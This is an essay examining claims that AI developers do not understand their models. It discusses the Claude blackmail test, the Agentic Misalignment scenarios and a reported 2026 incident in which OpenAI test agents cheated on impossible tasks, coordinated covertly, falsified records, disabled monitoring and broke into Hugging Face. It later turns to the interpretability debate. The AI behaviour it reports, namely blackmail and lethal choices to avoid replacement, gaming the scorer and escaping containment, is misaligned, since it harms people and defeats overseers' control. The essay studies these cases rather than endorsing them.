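Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with a long document about its safety tests. The blogger Simon Willison quoted the document's description of the blackmail test. The testers asked Claude to act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to emails implying that the company would soon replace Claude with a new AI system, and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. eWeek's *New AI Model Threatens Blackmail After Implication It Might Be Replaced* reports that the testers also told Claude to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

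Claude often threatened to expose the affair if the engineer went ahead. It did so in 84% of runs when the emails said that the new system shared Claude's values, and even more often when they implied that it did not. But the testers had designed the scenario so that Claude could only blackmail the engineer or accept being replaced. Anthropic reported that when Claude had more options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to the people making the decision. The 84% rate therefore applies to one artificial dilemma and can't be used to estimate how often Claude would blackmail anyone in ordinary use.

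In June an Axios column called it an "indisputable truth" that AI companies "don't know exactly why or how" their language models work, and used the blackmail as an example. The column told readers that the emails were fictional and that this was responsible safety testing, but not that the testers had closed off the other options. It first reported that Anthropic was "unsure why" Claude had made the threat, then said more strongly that the company "doesn't know why its machine went rogue and malicious." By the end, it said that AI models were making things up and threatening people, "and no one knows why".

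The columnists had also asked ChatGPT why nobody can explain how it works, and had someone at OpenAI check the answer. Anthropic sent them a statement that called understanding AI "an urgent issue to solve" and praised its own researchers' progress. The part that Axios printed did not describe how the test worked, though that would have told readers more about the blackmail.

### Salvaggio's objection

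Later in June, Eryk Salvaggio, an artist and researcher, replied that the blackmail was no great mystery. In *The Black Box Myth* (Salvaggio, 2025), he argued that the testers had "set the stage for drama" and that the model had continued the story, as language models do. Tech Policy Press, where Salvaggio was a fellow, published the essay.

He compared the blackmail with another of Anthropic's experiments, in which Claude processed information about trials of an imaginary drug called Zenavex. The researchers told it to "act boldly in service of your values". Claude wrote emails to the government and the news site ProPublica, reporting that the people running the trial had covered up patients' deaths. The same model behaved like a villain in one test and a hero in the other, but Salvaggio argues that it produced text to suit the prompt both times and made no moral decision in either.

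He accepts that nobody can trace how a network's numbers produce its words, and says that Amodei described this problem accurately in his 2025 essay. But he argues that talk of a black box makes readers imagine a hidden conscience or will, which makes the products seem more impressive. It also draws attention away from the harm that AI does to real people and towards "hypothetical systems". He thinks outsiders most need companies to disclose their training data, their hidden instructions to models and the criteria by which they judge answers, all of which the companies already know because they chose them.

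His point about the prompt has some experimental support. In *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a test by Wyatt Walls on a follow-up study that Anthropic published in June 2025. The test suggested that the models' efforts to preserve themselves depended on a single line in their instructions. Walls thought the line's hint was fairly obvious, but also found it worrying that one line could make such a difference, because people will write plenty of careless prompts in the real world.

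The prompt can't be the whole explanation, though. Anthropic's follow-up study, *Agentic misalignment*, tested 16 models from several developers and found that models "often disobeyed direct commands" against blackmail and similar behaviour. If a model simply did whatever its prompt suggested, a clear order not to blackmail anyone should have stopped it.

Models also responded differently to the same prompt. A commentary by the Institute for Law & AI describes a more extreme scenario from this research, in which a model could avoid replacement by letting a man called Kyle die. DeepSeek-R1 let him die 94% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 never did. Since both models faced the same scenario, the difference must come from the models and how their developers trained them. Salvaggio explains why a test like this is likely to produce some blackmail, but not why one model resorts to it and another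 doesn't.

Whether the model "decided" anything also matters little for safety. In the Zenavex experiment, Claude had an email account and used it. If a company connects a model to its email, a threat the model generates because it suits the story will still reach a real engineer.

Salvaggio's argument about marketing is plausible but harder to assess. He concedes that without a sense of awe, a lack of control over a technology just "makes it a shoddy system". Saying that a product threatens people, and that its makers don't know why, is also a strange way to sell office software. But Anthropic may have gained a reputation both for powerful models and for honesty about them. Whatever its motives, it published the result, and outsiders could criticise the test only because it had described the set-up.

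### What Anthropic found a year later

In May 2026 Anthropic published a fuller answer to the question Axios had raised. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) confirms that after the tests of Claude 4 "it was not initially clear" what caused the failures. The researchers considered three explanations. The safety training might have rewarded the bad behaviour by accident. Training for other skills might have had a harmful side effect. Or the safety training might have had gaps, so that in unfamiliar situations Claude fell back on habits learned from its original training text.

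The researchers now think the gaps in safety training were largely responsible. Almost all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of ordinary chats, but in the blackmail test Claude was working as an agent that could read and send emails. They think Claude treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved the way AI systems tend to in fiction.

Several experiments support this. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, as if it had stepped out of the character that safety training had taught it. The researchers also trained models on documents about Claude's principles and on fiction in which AI systems behave well. This training reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. Further training did not undo the improvement, as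 it probably would have if the original rewards had caused the problem.

This explanation resembles Salvaggio's, since he too had compared the test to asking a model for a story. It also supports his demand for disclosure, because the likely cause was the mix of data in Claude's safety training, which Anthropic knew and outsiders did not. But disclosure alone might not have been enough to explain the behavior. Anthropic had all of this information in 2025 and still had to train many versions of its models to choose between three explanations. Most of those models were versions of Sonnet 4 or Haiku 4.5, so the account of Opus 4 itself is partly an inference.

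So Axios was right in June 2025 that Anthropic did not know why Claude had made its threats. But this was an ordinary research question that the company could investigate, and the answer concerns training. Nobody has shown which computations inside Claude lead it to write a blackmail email, and Anthropic did not need to know this to reduce the problem.

A good score on the test does not prove that a developer understands the problem either. The Next Web (2026) reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero for this kind of misbehaviour. But Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios similar to the test. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training may fix only the symptom, and they found that Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved far more often than later models in situations unlike those in its training.

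In one experiment, they trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations. This only reduced its misbehaviour from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the assistant reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%. They got the same improvement from a much smaller set of conversations in which a user faced a dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. They hypothesise that these conversations work so well because they teach ethical reasoning as well as correct answers, but they describe the result as surprising.

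### The break-in at Hugging Face

The blackmail was fictional, but in July 2026 OpenAI's models attacked a real company. OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, a collection of hacking exercises. It had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone in an isolated environment. Many found a way to communicate with each other, and hundreds then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

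OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate, two from the evaluation organisation METR and one from the non-profit Redwood Research. They spent six days at the company and examined about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions, including the reasoning the agents wrote out as they worked. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack.

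The investigators could explain much of why this happened. Many of the exercises were impossible to solve in the intended way, which ExploitGym's designers had not realised. Agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and found a general method within hours. But they believed the automatic scorer would read their records and fail them for cheating, so they tried to make the cheating look legitimate. They attacked Hugging Face mainly in the hope of finding out how the scorer worked. In fact, OpenAI had not set up the scorer to check their records for cheating, and METR thinks the original cheat would have worked.

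The agents also recognised that they were doing something they shouldn't. Axios, in its September column, quoted one agent that noted the attack was outside its task, then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found that agents generally tried to help one another, and that some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. Greenblatt, the investigator from Redwood Research, wrote in a summary of the findings that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans" (2026). At least one agent called the activity malicious and refused to take part. A reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, the LessWrong version of the report, asked for that agent's name so that people could honour it.

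None of this required reading the models' weights. The investigators explained the attack as a detective would explain a crime, in terms of what the agents wanted, believed and had the opportunity to do. This explanation is useful because it suggests precautions, such as removing impossible exercises and making sure that agents really are isolated.

### How far to trust the agents' reasoning

A model's account of itself may be false, as when Claude said it had carried the 1. There are some reasons to trust the evidence more in this case. Claude described its method afterwards, while OpenAI's agents wrote their reasoning as they worked and then acted on it. The agents also tried hard to falsify the records of their actions but did not seem to try to falsify their reasoning. METR suggests that this may be because OpenAI tries not to train models on this reasoning, so they may have learned that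 nobody scores it. Still, written reasoning can leave out some causes of a model's behavior.

The investigators also had far too much material to read, so they relied on AI agents to analyse it. These analysis agents made mistakes that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model as about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR found that the model tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, and METR could not rule out that it had lied. About 7% of the records also contained faked results, though the ones METR found were small, obvious tests.

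The largest gap concerns training. The agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how the behaviour arose, and OpenAI removed some details of the main model's training from the published report. One researcher mentioned that the agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. That might explain why they followed one another's requests so readily, but the investigators could not pursue it. Nor could the investigators question the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated it. Anthropic had tested its ideas about the blackmail by changing the scenario and retraining models, but METR could do neither with the model responsible for most of the attack.

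According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future investigators to go further and examine whether particular training runs reinforced the bad behaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the company's planned remedies would deal with the cause. METR acknowledges that this might take weeks or months.

Some readers thought OpenAI had controlled the investigation too tightly. One LessWrong commenter wanted outsiders to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates plane crashes. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. It admits that it considered whether treating OpenAI harshly would discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, but says it stands by its conclusions.

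### From the break-in to the Senate

In September, an Axios column opened with the familiar claim that companies "can't fully control their AI because they don't fully understand it", and gave the break-in as an example of what can go wrong. This was better reporting than the blackmail column, since it quoted an agent's reasoning and mentioned that the investigators had relied on unreliable AI analysts. But the quoted reasoning partly explains why the agents did it, and the word "because" gives too much weight to the builders' ignorance.

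The agents also needed a way to reach one another and the internet. They reached one another through a shared software service that, according to METR, was not designed to keep its users apart. Engineers understand that kind of software very well. Better knowledge of the models might have warned OpenAI that the agents would look for such an opening, but OpenAI could have closed it without that knowledge.

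Axios also quoted Altman as saying that "no one fully understands the consequences" of how capable AI is becoming. His remark is about the future of society, and people could say the same of a technology whose workings they understood perfectly. But in a column about the inner workings of models, it reads like another admission that OpenAI does not know how its products work.

Sanders relied on the claim more heavily than other senators. In August he told the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that they were investing in a technology that nobody can fully understand, predict or control (TechSpot, *Bernie Sanders tells OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta to pause AI development*, 2026), which is almost the wording of the 2023 open letter. In September he announced a bill to ban superintelligence and to pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules. He says AI leaders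 openly admit that they only partly understand the technology and that it is "escaping their control" (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, 2026).

The second half of that sentence provides most of the support for stricter rules. Hundreds of agents had just escaped OpenAI's control, which would be a reason for such rules even if researchers could explain every step. Companies' ignorance strengthens the case mainly by making it harder for them to show that the same thing won't happen again.

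Other senators asked for things that companies could provide without better understanding their models. Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an investigation and demanded details of the break-in. Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, wanted federal cybersecurity agencies to have the information they need to assess OpenAI's models. OpenAI replied that it had already investigated the incident thoroughly and published a detailed report. In November, the Democrat Mark Kelly called for safeguards and "independent examiners in these companies" (Mills, 2026, *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter*), and Sanders again called for a pause.

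### Can a company foresee what it cannot explain?

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports his argument that the company's practices endanger the public and so amount to a "public nuisance" under state law. He wants a judge to make OpenAI change these practices and give up any profits from them. He also accuses the company of deceiving people about its safeguards.

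California Attorney General Bonta's office calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, and dismisses "science fiction fantasies" about rogue AI. The complaint alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, tested them without the protections it gives its public products, and missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it, days later.

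Bonta's office also says that OpenAI is "well aware" that its models "do not behave predictably". This is compatible with calling the attack predictable. Suppose a company runs 10,000 agents, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of trying to escape from its test environment. Nobody can say which agents will try, or what happens inside them when they do. But the company should expect about ten attempts, and if the agents act independently, the chance of no attempts is about 1 in 22,000. The company therefore has a good reason to build a secure environment and watch it closely.

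"Entirely foreseeable" may still be too strong. One of the people who investigated the attack called it "an absolutely wild incident" in a Planned Obsolescence essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. If it surprised a specialist in AI risk, OpenAI's staff probably did not expect it in detail either. But it is much easier to foresee that some agents would cheat and get out than that 700 of them would organise an attack lasting more than two days. In negligence cases, courts generally ask whether a defendant could foresee the kind of harm that occurred, not its exact course. Bonta is suing over a public nuisance and unfair business practices, so the legal test may differ, but the same distinction matters to anyone deciding whether OpenAI was at fault.

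It also depends on what exactly the company did not know.

| What the company did not know | Effect on the case against it |
|---|---|
| Which computations in the model led to the attack | Little, because it could take precautions without knowing this |
| Which agents would try to escape, and when | Little, if it knew that some probably would |
| That its agents might escape at all | Helps the company, if it had received no warning |
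| That its agents had already escaped | Hurts the company, if reasonable monitoring would have shown it |

The admission that nobody understands these models belongs in the first two rows, so it makes a poor defence. It may even help Bonta, because a company that says it cannot predict its models has acknowledged that it needs to contain them. OpenAI's spokesperson responded to the lawsuit by complaining that California was singling the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. That reply has a similar problem, because it suggests not only that nobody yet knows how to make models behave reliably, but also that OpenAI knew about the danger.

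Bonta still has to show that the company had enough warning before July. OpenAI has since said that agents were using unauthorised message boards during training from May. If its staff noticed this at the time, they had a warning, and if nobody noticed, Bonta can argue that the monitoring was inadequate. He also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but any incidents after the attack could not have warned the company about it. The same goes for OpenAI's October report that agents had been able to disable monitoring. Later incidents do support his request for a court order, since they suggest that the danger continues.

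At a press conference, Bonta rejected "the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines" (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*, Wall Street Journal). Bender had made much the same complaint about Google in 2023. Explaining an agent's behaviour by its goals does not clear the people who ran it. If employees steal on a company's behalf, we can ask what they were thinking and also why their manager ignored the warnings. The same applies to METR's findings, which might seem to invite people to blame the machines because they describe agents that had motives and knew they were breaking the rules. The Institute for Law & AI even compares the models' behaviour in Anthropic's tests to acts committed with a guilty mind, though it adds that this does not mean they have "true" intentions.

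### What companies do not know and what they do not say

Bonta also accuses OpenAI of withholding information. His office says the company answered its subpoenas with public material and a few dozen redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. A coalition of state attorneys general has also demanded more openness, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The coalition described the main model as one that OpenAI had "released", although OpenAI told METR that it was a research model not intended for production.

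The sociologist Alondra Nelson argued at a 2026 conference that AI companies blur the line between what nobody can know and what they have chosen not to publish, such as test results and monitoring logs, according to *When the “Black Box Problem” Becomes the Default Message*. Some questions fall in between, because nobody has the answer yet but a company could find it with enough effort. What caused Claude's blackmail was one such question in 2025, and what role training played in the Hugging Face attack may be another. When a company says it doesn't know why its model did something, it is worth asking what it has done to find out and who else is allowed to investigate.

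If courts use companies' admissions of ignorance against them, companies may become less willing to answer questions and publish fewer such admissions. METR's worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators would apply here too. But Bonta's main accusation is that OpenAI promised strict control while it ignored or missed evidence that its agents were getting out. A company that published its doubts and tightened its tests accordingly would have a much better defence.

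## A 2026 paper that says we do understand

Bonta and Bender criticised companies for blaming their machines. In May 2026, *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, by Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel of Radboud University in the Netherlands, disputed the claim itself. It says that experts do know how neural networks work, and that saying otherwise is "inappropriate at best and malicious at worst".

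"Mysterianism" is the view that nobody can understand the human mind. Guest and colleagues think people have applied this view to machines that engineers designed and built, where it becomes mysticism. One of their examples comes from the 2023 open letter, which warned of "powerful digital minds" that not even their creators can understand.

### The case that we do understand

Guest and colleagues start from what builders plainly know. Builders know a network's structure, because they made it, and they know its purpose. They also know which mathematical function they want it to approximate, because they supply the inputs and the desired outputs.

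To argue that this is enough, Guest and colleagues compare neural networks with logistic regression, a standard statistical method for estimating the chance of something. It uses an S-shaped curve:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(x − μ)/s))

Suppose x is the number of hours a student studies for an exam, μ is the number that gives an even chance of passing, and s controls how gradually the curve rises. If μ is 10 and s is 2, a student who studies for 14 hours has a 1 / (1 + e^−2), or about 88%, chance of passing. Statisticians understand this method thoroughly. An artificial neuron can do almost the same thing by adding up its inputs and passing the total through a similar curve. If we understand one such unit, Guest and colleagues ask, "what is the difference when there are many hundreds or thousands?"

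Guest and colleagues also answer the complaint that nobody can predict what a network will do. They say that all computational systems, "from pendulums to databases", behave in ways that people cannot predict or control. A double pendulum, for example, is one pendulum hanging from the end of another. Physicists can't predict its motion for long, because a tiny change in the starting position soon leads to a completely different path, but they can write down its equations, and nobody concludes that they don't understand pendulums.

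Guest and colleagues accept that something is unknown, but they locate it in the data that a network stores in compressed form. If a library scans its documents and makes them searchable, a reader who wants to learn from the collection needs to understand the documents, not the paper or the search software. They think the same is true of neural networks, and that the main change over the years has been the amount of data. They put it at 9,000 data points in 1988, 14 million in an image collection in 2018, and nearly everything on the internet by 2025.

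Guest and colleagues add a philosophical argument that goes back to Leibniz. If we look inside a brain, we see physics and chemistry but never a thought. They hold that bridging this gap between the physical and the mental is "impossible in principle" in machines as well as brains, and that linking Marr's levels of explanation is a case of the same problem.

Finally, they offer an "error theory", an account of why so many people believe something false. They say that "understanding" has no technical meaning in these statements, and that people have co-opted the word to sell AI "through mystification". This fits Guest's earlier paper. *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?* (2025) treats AI as a relationship in which artefacts appear to do people's mental work, as when the alarm clock replaced the knocker-upper, a person paid to wake workers. Anyone who sees AI this way will naturally look to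 people, rather than the machine, for the source of the mystery.

### A chess engine with money on the game

The pseudonymous azakai replied in June with *We Don't Understand Neural Networks at the Algorithmic Level*. Azakai agrees that builders know a network's purpose and its arithmetic, the top and bottom of Marr's three levels, but says they don't know the middle level, the procedure that training has produced.

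Azakai's example is an ordinary chess engine, written by a programmer. Suppose you have bet money that you can beat it. You know its purpose, which is to win at chess, and it is running on a computer in front of you. Neither fact helps you choose a move, though the second would let you switch the computer off.

Knowing how far ahead the engine looks would help. Suppose it checks every sequence of three moves and then stops. If a typical position allows 30 moves, that is 27,000 sequences, and a fourth move would raise the number to 810,000. The engine will miss a threat that takes four moves to appear, so you can set a trap of that length. An engine that looked five moves ahead could have the same purpose and run on the same computer, but it would detect the trap. If the engine only played from a list of stored positions, you would need another plan, such as making odd moves until the game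 reached a position that wasn't on the list.

You could find out how far ahead a chess engine looks by reading its code, or by setting traps of different lengths and seeing which ones work. With an ordinary engine, you could also ask the programmer. But nobody chooses how far ahead a chess-playing neural network looks, or whether it calculates at all. Its builders train it to reproduce examples of good play, without specifying how it should do so.

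Guest and colleagues could answer that people can understand a system without knowing every detail of it. Azakai agrees, and treats understanding as a matter of degree. But how far ahead an engine looks is an important detail if it decides who wins the bet.

### Why one neuron does not explain many

Azakai responds to the comparison with logistic regression by arguing that a group of neurons can do things that no single neuron can. For example, a hallway light with a switch at each end should be on when exactly one switch is up. A single neuron that receives 1 for each up switch and 0 for each down switch can't control this light, because it only adds up its weighted inputs. If raising either switch alone pushes the total high enough to turn the light on, raising both pushes it higher still, so the light stays on.

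Three neurons can do it:

- Neuron A adds the two inputs.
- Neuron B adds the two inputs and subtracts 1, replacing any negative total with zero.
- Neuron C takes A's output and subtracts twice B's.

C gives 0 − 0 = 0 with both switches down, 1 − 0 = 1 with one up, and 2 − 2 = 0 with both up, so the light behaves correctly. If C subtracted B's output once instead of twice, it would give 2 − 1 = 1 with both switches up, and the light would be on whenever at least one switch was up. The network would then follow a different rule, with the same kind of neurons and the same connections.

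Guest and colleagues are right that anybody can work out the rule from three neurons, and that nothing magical happens when there are four. But the rule depends on how all the numbers combine, and a large model has billions of them. David Bau, who asked the White House to support interpretability, told Persuasion that researchers have "an embarrassment of data" to sift through.

Azakai draws a similar lesson from physics, where researchers knew how single particles behave long before they understood what follows for large collections of them. Gyges makes the same point about the phrase "just statistics", which he calls "correct but misleading". Rivers are just water, but someone who knows only that knows almost nothing about any particular river.

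The pendulum comparison has a different weakness. It shows that people can understand a system they can't predict, which is a good reply to the open letter, because the letter conflated understanding with prediction. But it doesn't show that people understand every such system. A neural network is in some ways the opposite of a double pendulum, because a computer can reproduce the network's output even when nobody can explain it.

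### What a network could do in theory

Azakai also appeals to two mathematical results. One says that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function, meaning one without sudden jumps. More exactly, take a continuous function f on a limited range of inputs and choose a margin of error ε, as small as you like. Then some network N with a single layer of neurons between input and output satisfies

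|f(x) − N(x)| < ε

for every input x in the range. A single neuron cannot do this. The other result says that a network run repeatedly, with enough time and memory, can carry out any procedure that a computer can. Researchers call such a system Turing complete.

These results show that the arithmetic of a network doesn't reveal its procedure, because almost any procedure is compatible with that arithmetic. But they show only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them or that a particular network is large enough. Azakai accepts this and calls it an open question whether training searches the space of all possible procedures.

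The results also don't prove that networks do anything clever. A network could approximate a function by dividing the inputs into many small ranges and giving each range its own answer, which is close to a lookup table. A network that did this could still be the kind of database that Guest and colleagues describe. Researchers have to look at trained networks to find out whether they work this way.

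### Does a network only store data?

Guest and colleagues write that networks "exclusively house data" and, as "turbo-charged statistical models", can provide only correlations. These claims are the part of their argument that evidence can test most directly, and the evidence counts strongly against them.

Researchers who train small networks on simple tasks sometimes see a sudden change called grokking. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), the network seems only to memorise its examples for a long time, then abruptly starts getting new ones right. As this happens, measures of its internal complexity usually fall, as if it had discarded the memorised examples and kept something more compact. A database, by contrast, would not get better at answering new questions if its records were deleted. The network that does clock arithmetic with waves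 also follows a procedure, and so does Claude when it adds 36 and 59.

Guest and colleagues might say that a compact procedure is just well-compressed data. Azakai thinks so too, and concludes that the two sides are describing the same thing. The writer Ted Chiang, whom azakai quotes, imagined a file with a million examples of arithmetic. The best way to shrink it would probably be to work out the rules of arithmetic and write a calculator program. If that counts as compressing data, then calling a model's procedure compression still leaves a procedure that nobody fully understands.

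The library comparison leaves this out because people designed the library's search software and know how it works. Azakai imagines a database of chess positions and results to which someone has secretly added a rule. When a position isn't in the records, the program tries every move two levels deep and reports what it finds. A user cannot tell whether an answer came from the records or the rule. To understand this system, we would need to know about the rule as well as the data.

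Language models constantly handle unfamiliar material. Azakai gave one a passage about a fantasy character called Crevyzik, a name surely absent from its training text, and the model correctly described what was happening to him. The model might represent names in a general way, as a program uses variables, but researchers don't know the details.

Guest and colleagues are still right to direct attention to the data. Google's Bengali story looked mysterious largely because its executives were wrong about the training data, and Anthropic traced Claude's blackmail to a gap in its safety training. Salvaggio also thinks the data explains what models write. But data alone does not determine what a network learns. Cammarata's redesigned image model was trained on the same data as the original, but its neurons were far more readable. Azakai adds that larger networks often play better chess than smaller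 ones trained on the same games.

A subscriber to an Italian mailing list, who agrees that networks are comprehensible, also objected to the paper. In a thread named after it, *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, the subscriber argued that the real issue is reproducibility. A computer can search 14 million records in a moment, but training a large network takes so many calculations that hardly anyone can repeat it. This is a fair criticism of the idea that only the amount of data has changed. But it concerns who can afford to check a company's work, and a company with enough computers to repeat its own training run might understand the result no better after doing so.

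### Facts and words

Some of this dispute would disappear if both sides agreed on how to use "understand".

| Point in dispute | What it is about | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| Whether knowing a network's structure and purpose counts as understanding it | The word | Both uses are reasonable |
| Whether networks only store data and report correlations | Fact | Too strong, because some have learned procedures for arithmetic |
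| Whether training can find any procedure that a network could in theory carry out | Fact | Unknown |
| Whether anyone can link a network's parts to what it does | Partly each | Researchers have done it for some procedures, but not for thoughts or feelings |

The word "mechanistic" also causes confusion. When Guest and colleagues say that builders know the mechanistic structure of a network, they mean the structure that people designed. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses the word for the mechanism that training produced, which researchers typically don't know, so both claims can be true.

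The argument from Leibniz is weaker if we separate procedures from thoughts. Researchers worked out the method of the clock-arithmetic network without having to find a thought in it. If someone says that a model is conscious because nobody can explain it, Guest and colleagues have a good reply, since ignorance is not evidence of a mind. Azakai agrees that this inference is unsound, but says it is still true that researchers do not understand the procedure.

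Guest and colleagues also make their position harder to defend by saying that "understanding" is not a technical term here. If the word has no fixed meaning, people who apply it to the learned procedure are not making a mistake. They may still be communicating badly if their audience takes the word more broadly and is misled.

Philosophers have a more technical term, "epistemic opacity". *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) explains that Paul Humphreys introduced it to describe computer simulations. People program a climate model deliberately, yet it can be partly opaque to its developers because the whole is too complicated to follow. This supports Guest and colleagues' claim that neural networks are not unique, but it undermines their inference that we understand networks because we built them.

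People have had the same worry about ordinary software for decades. Eurozine describes a debate between two computer scientists, Haefner and Joseph Weizenbaum, an early critic of AI. The moderator, Michael Haller of *Der Spiegel*, said that complex operations are "often impenetrable even to the programmers who wrote the program". Haefner agreed and thought this was dangerous. But somebody wrote each part of such a program for a reason, which is not true of a network's weights.

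### Does mystery sell AI?

The charge of mystification is older than the paper. Making Science Public (2026) credits Alexander Campolo and Kate Crawford with the phrase "enchanted determinism" in 2020, and says the enchantment of generative AI was "not altogether unintentional". Thomasen and Kellen (2025), in *Smoke & Mirrors*, apply the phrase to law. On this view, companies that present their technology as magical can avoid legal or moral responsibility for what it does. *The magic of AI* (2026), which introduces a set of anthropological papers, argues that belief in AI's autonomy hides the human labour and power behind it.

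Companies do use the imagery of magic to sell AI. *Imposing AI* (2025), a study of software interfaces, found this imagery spreading "at an unprecedented level", often with the purple gradients that people associate with magic. The study notes that this presents AI as an all-purpose tool without saying what it cannot do. But technology companies used the imagery of magic long before chatbots. Steve Jobs said in 2007 that the iPhone's touchscreen worked like magic, even though Apple's engineers presumably understood it.

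There is also evidence that a sense of magic attracts customers. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, used cross-country data and six further studies to show that people who know less about AI are typically more open to using it. These people were more likely to find AI magical and to feel awe when it did something that seemed to require human qualities, though they did not think it more capable or more ethical than other people did. The link depended on the kind of task, as we would expect if the sense of magic explains it. Tully and colleagues suggest that companies might benefit from keeping an "aura of magic", because explaining AI could make it less appealing.

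This is the best support for the sales charge, but it concerns what customers know, not the builders' knowledge that the claim is about. Somebody can find a chatbot magical while assuming that its engineers understand it perfectly. A direct test would be to tell some customers that even the builders can't explain the product, and see whether they were more likely to want it than customers who weren't told. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) describes an experiment that used an article with the phrase "nobody knows exactly how", but the paper is about language that makes AI sound human.

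Explaining a trick doesn't always stop people from believing in it, either. The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) gives the example of the Fox sisters, who became famous in the 19th century for knocks they said came from spirits. One of them eventually admitted that she had made the noises by cracking her joints, but Spiritualism stayed about as popular as before.

The sales charge also fits poorly with the claim's appearance in papers that had no chatbot to sell. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022), which appeared months before ChatGPT, reports a common criticism of neural networks as models of the brain, that they "replace one black box with another". Decades earlier, *Implications of neural networks for how we think about brain function* had argued that it was futile to explain a real neural network cell by cell, and that we can predict very little about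 what a system's cells will do from knowing its function.

Pope Leo XIV called for more interpretability research in his 2026 encyclical on AI, according to *Reify This*, an essay on the field in The Ideas Letter. In August 2026, three months after Guest and colleagues published their paper, *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* still described interpreting networks with billions of weights as "an unsolved problem".

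Anthropologists have begun to study how AI engineers themselves talk about magic. *Toward a phenomenology of mystification: The ambivalence of magic among AI technologists* (2026) is based on ethnographic work, and its subtitle suggests that this talk is more complicated than a sales pitch. Although its subject is mystification, the paper takes for granted that the models are "so opaque" that experiments are often the only way to study their inner workings.

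Other critics share parts of the argument. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, call language models "remarkably good generative statistical models of human language" and complain about the myths surrounding them. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, says that scientists who talk earnestly about thinking machines draw on their audience's familiarity with science fiction. A reader can accept both points without believing that researchers know what procedure a model has learned.

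The closest match to Guest and colleagues' argument comes from the Mises Institute, which promotes free markets. Mises Wire's *Can We Understand AI?* also says that neural networks are not black boxes and that "the data is the thing we don't understand". It goes further and argues that deep learning models are "the most understandable" because they are the most accurate. That doesn't follow, because accuracy alone doesn't show why a model predicts well. As *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* points out, a model's predictions may rest on a real cause, an unexplained correlation or an accident of its training data.

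The two groups disagree about who benefits from the claim that nobody understands how these models work. Guest and colleagues think it helps companies sell AI. Mises Wire thinks it invites "more government intervention", and Andreessen Horowitz evidently had the same fear when it told two governments that the black box problem was solved. Both can be right, since the claim can attract some people to a product and alarm others. Azakai allows that a chief executive who says "We don't understand LLMs" may be trying to raise the company's value, but thinks a scientist who says it is usually just being humble.
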